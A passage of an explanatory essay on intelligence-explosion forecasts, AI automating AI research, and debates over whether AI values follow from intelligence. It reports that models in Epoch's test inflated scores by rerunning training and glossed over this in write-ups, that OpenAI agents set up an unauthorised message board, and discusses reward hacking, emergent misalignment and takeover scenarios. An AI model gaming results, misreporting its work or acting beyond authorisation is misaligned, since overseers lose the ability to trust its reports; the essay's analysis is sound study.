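The two estimates differ because they count different things. Imagine that computing power becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and a laboratory keeps the same number of staff but uses 400 times as much computing power for research. Measured in raw computing power, its response to the lower price is strong, with an elasticity of 2.6. But suppose its largest AI model also takes 400 times as much computing power to train as before. If useful experiments have to be nearly as large as that model, the laboratory can run no more of them than before, and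 each costs 40 times as much relative to wages. The number of experiments per researcher has not changed despite the higher price, so the elasticity measured in experiments is zero.

Both estimates are unreliable. Whitfill and Wu did not have figures for research computing at each company, so they took a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption, which they acknowledge could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated the price of computing differently. That is below the threshold of 1, but too close to it to be sure the true value is also below.

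The disagreement is over whether small experiments are informative about large models. Eth and Davidson are hopeful, because OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from experiments with less than a thousandth of its computing power, and because better software reduces the computing power needed for an experiment of any given size. But they concede that experiments on very old, small models may reveal little about much more advanced ones. Whitfill and Wu add that extrapolating from small experiments would remove the bottleneck only if the ability to do it kept improving as models grew, which a sufficiently capable AI researcher might or might not manage.

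### AI 2027 and its revisions

The best-known forecast of this kind is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, with Eli Lifland and three others. In it, AI takes over all coding at a leading company and becomes superintelligent during 2027. Kokotajlo and his colleagues presented this as plausible, not as their median forecast.

The research behind the scenario relies less on *r* than Davidson and Houlden's model does. It defines a series of milestones, estimates how long people would take to get from each to the next without AI's help, and divides that time by how much AI would speed up the work. For example, a step that would take people five years takes one year if AI makes research five times as fast, and less if the speed-up grows along the way. According to Davidson and Houlden, the forecast is that AI will go from coding better than any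 human to far surpassing the best human AI researchers in about eight months, and become superintelligent in every cognitive domain five months later. They estimate very roughly that their own model gives a 20 per cent chance of something faster.

AI 2027 gives dates for its predictions, so people can check them. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo reported in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had gone at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. At that rate, the takeoff would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. They later raised their estimate to about 75 per cent.

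In their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) changed how they predict the automation of coding. They had relied on METR's measure of task length, but it was unclear what length would amount to full automation, or whether any finite length would. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers. They also put progress at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace. For the first time, they took into account that a company has to train a model before it can benefit from better software. This last change made very fast takeoffs less likely in their forecast.

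Then the forecast moved sharply the other way. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from this that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. Earlier in the year Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given even odds that AI would replace human AI researchers before 2029. All of them now expect this to happen in 2027, unless people deliberately slow it down. They define replacement as the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI.

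This last revision depends heavily on one estimate, and METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. The revision also affects when the takeoff starts more than how fast it goes. A company whose researchers work twice as fast with AI will reach full automation sooner, but that alone does not show whether progress would then accelerate or fizzle out. Of the changes to the forecast, the August allowance for training time bears most directly on the takeoff's speed, and it made the forecast slower.

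### Why the length of the loop matters

Ord's paper, also from August 2026, shows that training time can change what kind of growth is possible. The equation for *A* treats improvement as continuous, as if each tiny gain immediately helped with the next. In practice, the loop has a generation time, because a company has to design, train and test a system before it can help build another.

A singularity in Ord's sense, in which capability becomes infinite on a definite date, is impossible unless the generation time, the length of one trip round the loop, shrinks towards zero. If every trip takes a month, the loop has run a finite number of times by any given date. Each run has added a finite amount, so capability is still finite, however large the steps are and however quickly they grow. The same is true if the trips become shorter but never take less than a day, or a second.

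If the exponent is 2 and *A* and *k* both start at 1, continuous growth reaches infinity after exactly a year. If a delay makes the improvements arrive in monthly steps instead, each based on the level of *A* at the start of the month, *A* rises only about sevenfold in that year but is close to six million by month 18. Ord's result rules out infinite growth but still allows enormous growth. However, the last of those monthly steps is a 700-fold gain, which is hard to believe of any real training run.

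According to Ord, a singularity occurs if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the improvements add up without limit. Solomonoff's model meets both conditions because each doubling of computer speed takes half as long as the last. Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 years and so on, like those in the first of Moravec's series, add up without limit, so they produce no singularity even if capability multiplies by 2^*A* with every generation. If the *n*th generation takes 1/n^1.01 years, the total is finite, and adding 1, then 1/2, then 1/3 and so on to capability is enough to produce a singularity. It would take about a century to arrive, so a singularity need not be fast.

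Eth and Davidson had already considered whether training runs could keep getting shorter. If the first run takes two months and each later one is 10 per cent shorter, an infinite series of runs would take 20 months in total. A company could achieve this by using part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run instead of improving the model. Ord accepts the arithmetic but expects the generation time to reach a minimum. Some loops are very short, such as an AI rewriting the software tools around itself, but they improve only a small part of the system and soon stop producing gains. Better training methods take months to produce results, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making process would take decades.

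The floor on training time strongly affects how much efficiency rises before growth becomes exponential. If each generation in Eth and Davidson's example doubles efficiency and no training run can take less than a month, runs reach the floor after about ten months, when efficiency has risen 128-fold. Efficiency then doubles once a month. If the floor is a week, runs reach it after about 18 months, when efficiency has risen two-million-fold. In both cases, growth is faster than exponential until runs reach the floor, and exponential after that. Ord thinks this is a plausible course for a real explosion, with a final phase in which capability levels off.

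Davidson and Houlden tested a version of their model that includes training time and found that the results barely changed. But they assumed that training time could halve each time the pace of progress doubled, with no minimum. Ord's argument challenges this assumption. His argument would have little effect on a forecast of three years' progress in one year if training runs could shrink to a few days, but would change it considerably if they could not get much below a month.

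It also follows that early measurements cannot settle whether there will be a singularity. If capability grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after, it would be growing faster than exponentially but might never become infinite. An *r* above 1 over some range is evidence for an explosion, but *r* could fall later, and the generation time could stop shrinking. Ord suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times, which would be easier to measure than *r*. He also warns against taking much comfort from the absence of a singularity, because even a steady tenfold speed-up could be dangerous.

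### More labour or more intelligence

In these models, a higher *A* means more AI researchers, but does not make them more intelligent. Ord calls runaway growth in *A* an efficiency explosion or a labour explosion, and writes that nobody using this approach has yet modelled an explosion of intelligence itself. Ord regards the models as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent, and presumably would when that was more effective.

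Davidson and Houlden include intelligence indirectly. If a more capable model speeds up research as much as twice as many copies of the old model would, they count the change as one doubling of software. This lets them use a single number, but it does not show what the AI can do, so the feedback equation alone does not predict superintelligence. To describe the outcome, they use a conversion from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who guesses how a rise in effective computing power would move an AI up the ranking of people in a profession. With this conversion, six years of progress at recent rates might turn 30,000 AIs at the level of top experts into 30 million superintelligent ones, each thinking four times as fast as before.

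Efficiency could even become infinite without producing a superintelligence. Ord notes that much recent progress has come from training on tasks with answers that a computer can check, such as mathematics and code. An AI with unlimited computing power might master those and still do poorly at work that nobody knows how to score. Other measures can become infinite with even less effect. If a machine's error rate falls to zero, the average time between its errors becomes infinite, but the machine has only become perfect at one kind of task. Ord says the same of METR's measure of task length, because an infinite score would mean perfect reliability on tasks like those in the test, but would not show that the AI was creative or could learn quickly from a few examples.

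## 2026: measurements of AI speeding up AI research

Davidson and Houlden's simulations start when AI can replace every researcher at a company. In a paper published on 28 September 2026, Chan and colleagues argued that leading companies were approaching that point fast enough that heads of government should prepare for an intelligence explosion. Only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI. Automating their work could add the equivalent of millions more, because companies can run many copies of a system at once. Olson reported in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (2026) that in one of the paper's scenarios, a year's worth of advances takes weeks.

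Their most striking evidence comes from Anthropic, where in August 2026 AI completed 26 per cent of internal research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier.

### What a quarter of the work is worth

Doing a quarter of the work does not make research a quarter faster, or four times faster. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI takes over 26 days' worth of the work and does it instantly. The other 74 days' worth still takes 74 days, so the project goes 100/74, or 1.35, times as fast. If AI does a share *s* of the work in no time and the rest takes as long as before,

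speed-up = 1 / (1 − s)

Research goes twice as fast when AI does 50 per cent of the work, 10 times as fast at 90 per cent, and 100 times as fast at 99 per cent. Raising AI's share from 1 per cent to 26 adds about a third to the pace of research, while raising it from 90 per cent to 99 multiplies the pace by ten. The few tasks AI still can't do can therefore affect the pace more than all the tasks it has already taken over.

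Two figures give little basis for predicting when AI will be able to do the tasks that are hardest to automate. If AI's share of the work keeps rising by 25 percentage points every five months, it will reach 51 per cent in January 2027, for a speed-up of about twofold. If the ratio of AI's work to people's work grows by the same factor as it did between March and August, AI's share will reach 92 per cent in January, for a speed-up of about 13-fold.

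The share can also overstate or understate how much AI speeds up research. Suppose staff still complete the same 100 tasks a month, and AI completes another 35 that nobody would otherwise have bothered with. AI now does 26 per cent of the tasks, but the important research goes no faster. But Anthropic's figure leaves out work that people do in close collaboration with AI. If AI helps them do the remaining 74 per cent one and a half times as fast, research as a whole goes about twice as fast.

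Counting code raises a similar problem. In July, METR (2026) published a note on what an eightfold rise in code output at Anthropic implied for its research. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work, a standard economic formula gives a speed-up of 8^0.5, or 2.83. The other formulas in the note also give more than 2. But all of these formulas assume that each line of code is as useful as a line written before 2025. If nothing can replace the other half of the job, research can at most double in pace and use twice as much code, so at least three-quarters of Anthropic's code would be surplus.

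### Measuring the pace at Anthropic

A controlled trial would avoid these problems by having developers do some tasks with AI and others without it. METR ran one, but METR (2026) explained in February that the results had become unreliable. More and more developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and losing them probably made the measured speed-up too low. Others ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task took. METR thought AI was probably helping developers more than it had in early 2025, but had only very weak evidence of how much.

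METR then tried measuring what the research produced. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was progressing at about twice its historical rate. METR staff had spent eleven weeks there, interviewing employees and studying internal data. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous 19 months (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

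The interval does not cover all the uncertainty. Lorica points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. To explain this, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

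METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration implies that, without AI, the pace would have risen from 1 to about 1.2 instead of 2. Automated research can't explain the acceleration over the whole year, because AI was doing only about 1 per cent of Anthropic's work on its own as late as March. METR thought other factors probably contributed to the faster progress of late 2025.

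Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Anthropic's public estimate was also more cautious than its private one. Its August public report called the speed-up from AI significant but short of a doubling. The private version, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), gave a central estimate just below a twofold speed-up and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

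### Giving AI a whole research project

Most of Anthropic's public evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. In two other tests, AI had to carry out research from start to finish, and it did much worse.

In October, Epoch AI published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), a test in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 tried to invent a better way of training a model after its main training. Each had 3,000 hours on specialised chips and no internet access. Epoch compared their methods with a recent human one, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither AI had seen the paper that introduced it. Sol's method at first seemed to achieve 35 per cent of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower. When Epoch compared the methods at similar training times and excluded gains from lucky reruns, the figure fell to 15 per cent. Fable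 5's method did not improve performance at all.

Both models inflated their results by repeating almost identical training runs to get a good score by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" while it was working, but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol left its own reruns out. If people have to check every result for tricks like this, that will limit how fast the loop can run.

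The test was severe because it compared AI with a successful paper. Most human projects don't succeed to that degree, and a typical researcher might also have failed with the same resources. The test also covered only one invention, and Epoch can't simply repeat it on newer models because they have probably learned about the human method in training. Even with that likely advantage, GPT-6 Astra, which partly rebuilt the human method and got the highest score of any model, did not match the human method's performance.

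Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used broader questions from two unpublished papers. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a table of data no longer fits the patterns a model has learned. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model usage, and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers graded the agent's two papers 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, and rejected both.

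The agents did all the engineering. They repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Nine of the eleven collaborators whom Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

The agents lacked judgement. Their first ideas resembled those of the human authors, but the agents abandoned these ideas after small, weak experiments. One agent planned to spend 42 hours exploring but settled on an approach after five. Their own AI reviewer never accepted a draft over fifteen rounds of revision, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of rethinking the research. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

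Two papers are a tiny sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the work, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. A different agent might have done better, although a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures. Later models still fall short on a related test. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on tasks from Epoch's own work.

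Agents could speed up research a lot despite these failures. If engineering takes up half of a project and agents do it instantly, people can finish twice as many projects. A much larger speed-up would also require agents to get better at deciding what to try and when to give up.

### How much of AI research has a clear score?

Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much progress at leading companies depends on open-ended research. Some of that progress comes from raising a known score, which agents already do very well. For example, agents have beaten human experts at training small language models efficiently.

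Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. He has since shortened his forecast, partly because of AI's progress on problems whose answers a computer can check. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. His forecast is plausible if a company can break most AI research into problems with clear scores. Otherwise, AI could keep proving famous theorems and still be poor at choosing which experiment to run next.

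AI researchers were divided even before these results. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most expected AI to progress from helping with code to doing research on its own, but they disagreed about what would happen next. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at leading companies. The company researchers may know more, since they see unreleased models, but people who expect explosive growth may be more likely to join such companies.

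Twenty out of 25 is not a reliable estimate of wider opinion. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and those who agreed to take part may have been more worried than those who didn't. Ten of the 25 came through professional contacts or other participants' recommendations, and seven were chosen because they had published on AI-assisted research or intelligence explosions.

### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

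The day before Chan and colleagues published their warning, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the feedback loop was much too weak to cause an explosion. He estimated that it would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He argued that AI has kept up its pace of progress only by using exponentially more resources, and that ideas keep getting harder to find. Much of the benefit of better AI may therefore go toward maintaining the current rate of progress.

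Like the chain reaction Yudkowsky compares it to, the loop of AI speeding up AI research sustains itself only if each improvement leads to another at least as large. If the loop is five times too weak, each improvement leads to another only a fifth as large, so an improvement of 100 units leads to 20 more, then 4, then 0.8, and the total never exceeds 125. If it is ten times too weak, the total stops at about 111. In these two cases, AI would add only 11 to 25 per cent to what people achieved without it.

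Naam's estimate depends on how quickly ideas become harder to find, which nobody has measured well. Even the low end of Davidson and Houlden's range for *r*, 0.4, is below the threshold by a factor of only 2.5. They may have been too optimistic, particularly if computing power for experiments runs short, but Naam's figure would hold only under conditions well outside the range they considered likely.

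The other weak input is Naam's estimate of the loop's present strength, which is based partly on data from OpenAI. People still do most of the research, and automation speeds it up mainly at the end, when AI takes over the last tasks, so a loop that looks weak now could become much stronger. Naam also wrote that there were no signs of runaway acceleration. Six weeks later METR published its estimate for Anthropic, which was higher than many well-informed people had expected, though it is not evidence of a runaway process. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Naam acknowledged that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he might be doing the same.

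He and his opponents agree that AI is improving very quickly. In December 2025, Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that algorithms were becoming about six times as efficient each year. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms, rather than more computing power, had produced most of the recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, fewer than outsiders had typically estimated.

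Kaplan's account supports one assumption behind a software-only explosion, that AI can improve a great deal without much larger training runs. It doesn't show that AI could improve this much without more computing power for research. Kaplan called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for research, and companies' supply of it was growing while they found the better algorithms.

The cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen even faster. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that it falls about 13-fold a year, though the rate varies greatly between tests. Scoring 75 per cent on a set of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and, less than 18 months later, 0.04 cents, a fall of more than 80-fold a year. Some of the decline may come from cheaper chips and price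 competition rather than better algorithms.

### Telling acceleration from steady fast progress

A cost that falls 13-fold every year is falling at a steady percentage rate, whereas in an intelligence explosion the rate itself would keep rising. METR's estimate for Anthropic doesn't show whether this is happening, because it is an average over about a year. The pace could have jumped to 1.9 times the old rate in October 2025 and stayed there, or climbed steadily from 1 to 2.8 times the old rate, and the average would be 1.9 either way. If these patterns continued, the average over the next six months would be 1.9 in the first case and about 3.25 in the second.

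The recent acceleration in AI progress could plausibly be a single jump. Epoch AI examined four measures of AI capability and found strong evidence that progress on three of them had sped up since 2023. But the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and a steeper one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. One new technique could explain that change without any feedback loop. A loop would become a much better explanation if the next few years brought a third line steeper than the second, and then a fourth that was steeper still.

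Growth in a combined total can also speed up when each part of it is growing at a constant rate. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic about 10-fold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share of it rose. Suppose one company has revenue of 10 and triples it every year, while another has 1 and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue goes from 11 to 40, 190 and 1,270, so its annual growth rises from 3.6-fold to 4.8-fold and then 6.7-fold. The best evidence of acceleration would therefore come from following one company, or one kind of system, over several years.

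It would also have to include models that the public can't use. Seventeen of the 25 researchers Field and colleagues interviewed expected companies and governments to increasingly keep the AI systems most useful for research to themselves. Mowshowitz writes that from Anthropic's public models alone, one could argue that there had been a single leap with Claude Mythos and no other change in pace. Adding Anthropic's recent internal models makes that hard to believe, and raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

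A company's progress might keep accelerating because it is buying more computers or hiring more people. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain Anthropic's acceleration. Evidence for the feedback loop would be stronger if progress kept accelerating while staff and computing power for experiments stayed the same.

Researchers could also test directly whether AI is getting better at improving AI. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Improves, Who Drives It* that a system can keep producing better agents by a fixed procedure that never improves itself. Epoch AI could repeat its invention test every few months, using human methods too new for the latest models to have seen. If the models' gains rose from 15 per cent of those from the human methods to 50 and then 100, the models would be acquiring the skill required for a self-improvement loop. Epoch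 AI has also divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. The lowest ratings matter most, because the slowest tasks limit the speed-up.

Such tests will matter more as ordinary benchmarks become less useful. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. When a model already gets nearly every question right, a successor twice as good at research can score barely any higher.

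## 2025 and 2026: new arguments over whether values come with intelligence

Tests of research skill don't show what goals an AI would have once it could do all the research itself. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at MIRI, gave a bleak answer in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose fourth chapter is titled "You Don't Get What You Train For".

### Trained behaviour and the goals behind it

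In *Orthogonality*, one of the book's online supplements, Yudkowsky and Soares repeat the recipe for a paperclip seeker, replacing the paperclips with tiny titanium cubes. They concede that the recipe has no bearing on which goals are easy or hard to produce. They support the practical reading of the orthogonality thesis with a separate claim about training.

Developers train a model by gradient descent, which adjusts its internal numbers a little at a time towards behaviour that scores better. The score depends on what the model does, not on why. Suppose people rate a model's answers and training favours whatever gets high ratings. Three models whose goals are to help people, to win praise and to get high ratings might all give the same answers, so the ratings can't distinguish them. Their behaviour may differ only later, when the model seeking high ratings gets access to the software that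 records them. Yudkowsky and Soares think the only preferences that gradient descent makes especially easy to instil are complex, weird and unintended ones.

On the podcast Clearer Thinking, the host asked Soares why people shouldn't take hope from today's chatbots, which mostly seem to be trying to help. Soares answered with an analogy to human evolution, which favoured people who left more descendants but didn't produce people who want as many as possible. In another supplement, *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, Yudkowsky and Soares observe that people would rather love a few children than spend all their time in sperm or egg donor clinics.

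They also use the familiar argument for goal preservation. An AI that keeps mispredicting biology experiments has a reason to correct itself, but one that wants to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall has no reason to change that goal. Reflection might even remove traits that people would like an AI to keep. A curious AI could delete its curiosity after deciding that it was a crude substitute for calculating what is worth finding out.

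The analogy with evolution is limited in an important way because developers test and retrain their models, whereas natural selection included no check on what people wanted. Dog breeders who wanted gentle dogs mostly got them, although nobody could fully define gentleness. However, those dogs live in much the same homes as their parents did, while a superintelligence would have options that no trainer had tested. A taste for sweetness led our ancestors to ripe fruit, and it now leads people to diet drinks with almost no food value. Evolution therefore shows that a goal can differ from what was selected for, but it is a poor guide to how often this would happen under careful training.

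### Heylighen and the frame problem

Francis Heylighen of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel reached nearly the opposite conclusion in August 2026, in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*. Mitchell had argued from psychology that intelligence comes with goals and values, whereas Heylighen starts with what keeps an organism alive. A thirsty animal looks for water, unlike a river that has run dry. Living things must keep rebuilding themselves or they die, and natural selection has given them quick tests of what is good or bad for them. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry before the poison can kill it. Heylighen thinks all values began with tests like this, and that even our sense of fairness has roots in old instincts.

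AI has no such history. If the power fails, a model stops and does nothing to restore it. Its makers built it to produce answers for other people, and the market favours models that please their users. Heylighen therefore sees no reason for AI to want to survive or dominate. He worries more about flattery, because chatbots have encouraged delusions and even suicide.

This may well explain where animals' values came from, but it doesn't show that values can't arise in other ways. AlphaGo Zero had no body to keep alive, yet it learned to prefer some board positions to others just from winning and losing. Heylighen allows that AI can have "acquired preferences" of this sort and distinguishes them from inherent values. The distinction matters for his claim that AI cannot suffer. It matters much less for whether AI is dangerous, since Bostrom's paperclip maximiser also gets its goal from its owners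 and protects its power supply only as a means to that goal.

Heylighen next claims that intelligence can't work without values because of the frame problem, the difficulty of working out what is relevant to a decision without first examining everything that might be. Suppose a household robot has to fetch a parcel from the porch. It should consider whether the door is locked and whether the step is icy, but it can ignore the neighbour's birthday and the depth of the Atlantic. If it has to rule out every irrelevant fact one by one, it will never fetch the parcel.

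The number of possibilities soon becomes too large for any computer to compare them all. Heylighen takes a chess game to have about 60 turns with about 30 possible moves at each, which gives 30^60, or roughly 4 × 10^88, possible games. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10^2000 forms. Animals avoid the problem because their values direct their attention. When a twig cracks, fear takes over an animal's attention and displaces whatever it was thinking about.

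Chess is an awkward example for Heylighen, because programs have played it better than any human for decades while examining only a minute fraction of the possible games. They score how promising each position looks and explore only the good ones. The score is a kind of value, so he is right that a search needs one, but it is a value about chess. Heylighen could answer that such shortcuts work only in their own fields, and that coping with the whole world takes something much broader. Even so, people with a broad sense of what is relevant can use it for opposite ends. A burglar looking at a house notices the alarm, the dog and the open window and ignores the curtains, and his sense of relevance is as human as the householder's. The frame problem is a good argument that intelligence requires some values, and perhaps that an AI has to learn what people find relevant, but it doesn't show that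 the AI must want what people want.

Heylighen also uses the frame problem against instrumental convergence. He argues that an AI trying to remove every obstacle to making paperclips would face an endless list, including hurricanes, rust, termites, sunspots and nesting birds. It would need a remedy for each and would have to check how the remedies interact. For example, replacing wood with metal keeps out termites, but metal can rust. He concludes that no intelligence could finish this task, and that scenarios in which AI exterminates humanity are "astronomically implausible".

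But nobody who seized power ever finished such a list. Julius Caesar took control of Rome without eliminating every obstacle, including the senators who later assassinated him. An AI would only have to deal with the main obstacles better than its opponents could create new ones. Companies already pursue profit, which is an open-ended goal, without examining every possibility.

### Values from text and goals from tasks

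According to Heylighen, language models avoid the frame problem by learning from people. A model continues a text in a way that is plausible given what people have written, and their writing reflects human values. If the text begins "Killing innocent people is", the model will almost certainly continue with a condemnation. If someone asks for a design that maximises paperclip production, the model will not propose human flesh as a raw material, even if it has learned how to use flesh that way, because almost nothing people have written would make that answer plausible. Because the model has learned knowledge and values together, Heylighen thinks the orthogonality thesis does not apply to it.

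This is his strongest point against the practical reading, because it concerns how companies build AI. But people have also written confessions, propaganda and many speeches for villains, and a model learns to continue those too. The plausible continuation depends on whose words the model is producing. Developers can't assume the speaker will stay the same, because in cases of emergent misalignment, a little training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model malicious about unrelated things.

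Training also rewards more than plausibility. Companies use reinforcement learning to teach models long tasks, such as repairing a large program, and the reward may depend only on whether the program passes its tests. A trick that works earns the reward, however odd a human author would find it. The OpenAI agents that set up an unauthorised message board in July 2026 took steps that their users would not have found satisfactory.

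Training on long tasks could also give an agent something like a drive, which may make it as persistent as a thirsty animal while the job lasts. In week-long training jobs with crashes, missing files and lost connections, agents that keep notes, save copies of their work and return to the job after each interruption will finish more often, so training strengthens those habits.

It is less clear whether the agent's goal would outlast the job. Training neither rewards nor penalises caring about what happens afterwards. An agent that wants to finish this week's repair and one that wants the company's software to work for ever could earn the same reward all week. Customers might even pay extra for the second kind, because an agent that looks after a website all year is more useful than one that needs new instructions every Monday.

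Heylighen does see a danger in agents that can copy themselves. If the copies vary, those that spread best will become more common, whether or not they are useful to people, and they might compete with us for electricity. Suppose one agent in a thousand is slightly better at obtaining computers, so that the ratio of its kind to the others rises by 10 per cent a week. Its kind will be in the majority within about 17 months, although nobody designed it to spread. Heylighen's account of where values come from implies that these agents could acquire the self-serving drives that today's models lack.

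### Intelligence as a society

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) also look forward to a future that includes agents that copy themselves. All three work with a research team at Google. They call the picture of a single giant mind improving itself "almost certainly wrong", because they think intelligence is social. Primates became more intelligent as their groups grew, and language let each human generation build on what the last one knew. Writing then let institutions preserve knowledge for longer than a human lifetime. A Sumerian scribe who kept the grain accounts did not understand their role in the wider economy, and Evans and colleagues argue that the accounting system was more intelligent than he was.

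They expect the next intelligence explosion to resemble the growth of a city of eight billion people and, eventually, trillions of AI agents. An agent with a hard problem might split into several copies, give each a part of the work and combine the results. A copy that got stuck could assemble a team of its own.

They argue that AI reasoning is already social, citing *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026), an experimental study that Evans and Agüera y Arcas co-wrote. Kim and colleagues gave 8,262 problems to two reasoning models and to ordinary models, including ones built from the same base. Another AI then read the models' written reasoning and counted conversational moves, such as answering one's own question or objecting to an earlier step. The share of solutions in which a model answered its own questions was about 35 percentage points higher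 for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 than for its ordinary counterpart, after adjusting for length. The AI judge also identified distinct voices in the reasoning. In one chemistry problem it found five, including a sceptic that rechecked assumptions and another voice that recalled similar reactions.

To test whether the conversation helps, Kim and colleagues altered a small relative of DeepSeek-R1 while it solved number puzzles. One puzzle was to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, which can be done with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The researchers found a pattern of internal activity that goes with expressions of surprise, such as "Oh!" in a conversation. Strengthening this pattern raised the model's accuracy on 1,024 puzzles from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent, and pushing it the other way lowered accuracy to 23.8 per cent.

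They also trained small models on such puzzles, rewarding correct answers and tidy formatting but not conversation. One model questioned and contradicted itself more and more as it improved. Models first trained on dialogues learned faster than models first trained on monologues about the same problems. In one comparison, the dialogue group reached 40 per cent accuracy and the monologue group 18 per cent. A model with neither kind of earlier training learned more slowly at first than one trained on dialogues, but eventually caught up.

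These results are good evidence that a model reasons better when it argues with itself, but weaker evidence that intelligence needs a society. Strengthening the surprise pattern also made the model check its result against the target about six more times per puzzle, and checking helps in arithmetic whether or not it sounds like a debate. Using a statistical model, Kim and colleagues attribute only about a fifth of the gain to checking and similar habits, but the rest need not come from anything social. All the voices also belonged to one model, and a person doing a crossword alone questions their own answers in much the same way. Kim and colleagues take no side on whether the model simulates a group or a single mind that imagines one.

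Even if powerful AI turns out to be a society, it could still take off fast. The growth models of 2025 already assume many AI researchers. A society of people and machines would move more slowly if people had to approve each step, and Evans and colleagues insist that people will stay involved. But the social nature of intelligence doesn't guarantee this, and a company in a race could save a lot of time by leaving people out.

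A society can also produce outcomes that hardly any of its members want, such as traffic jams. Evans and colleagues take this problem seriously. They compare training a model on human feedback to a parent correcting a child, and argue that this approach can't work for billions of agents. They propose institutions instead, with defined roles, like those of judge, attorney and jury, that work regardless of who fills them. For example, a labour department's AI might check whether a company's hiring software was unfair to some groups.

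Institutions would help most if the AIs in them were independent of one another. Twelve jurors who were copies of the same model would give a defendant much less protection than twelve strangers. Agents can also build their own institutions for bad purposes, as the OpenAI agents did with their message board.

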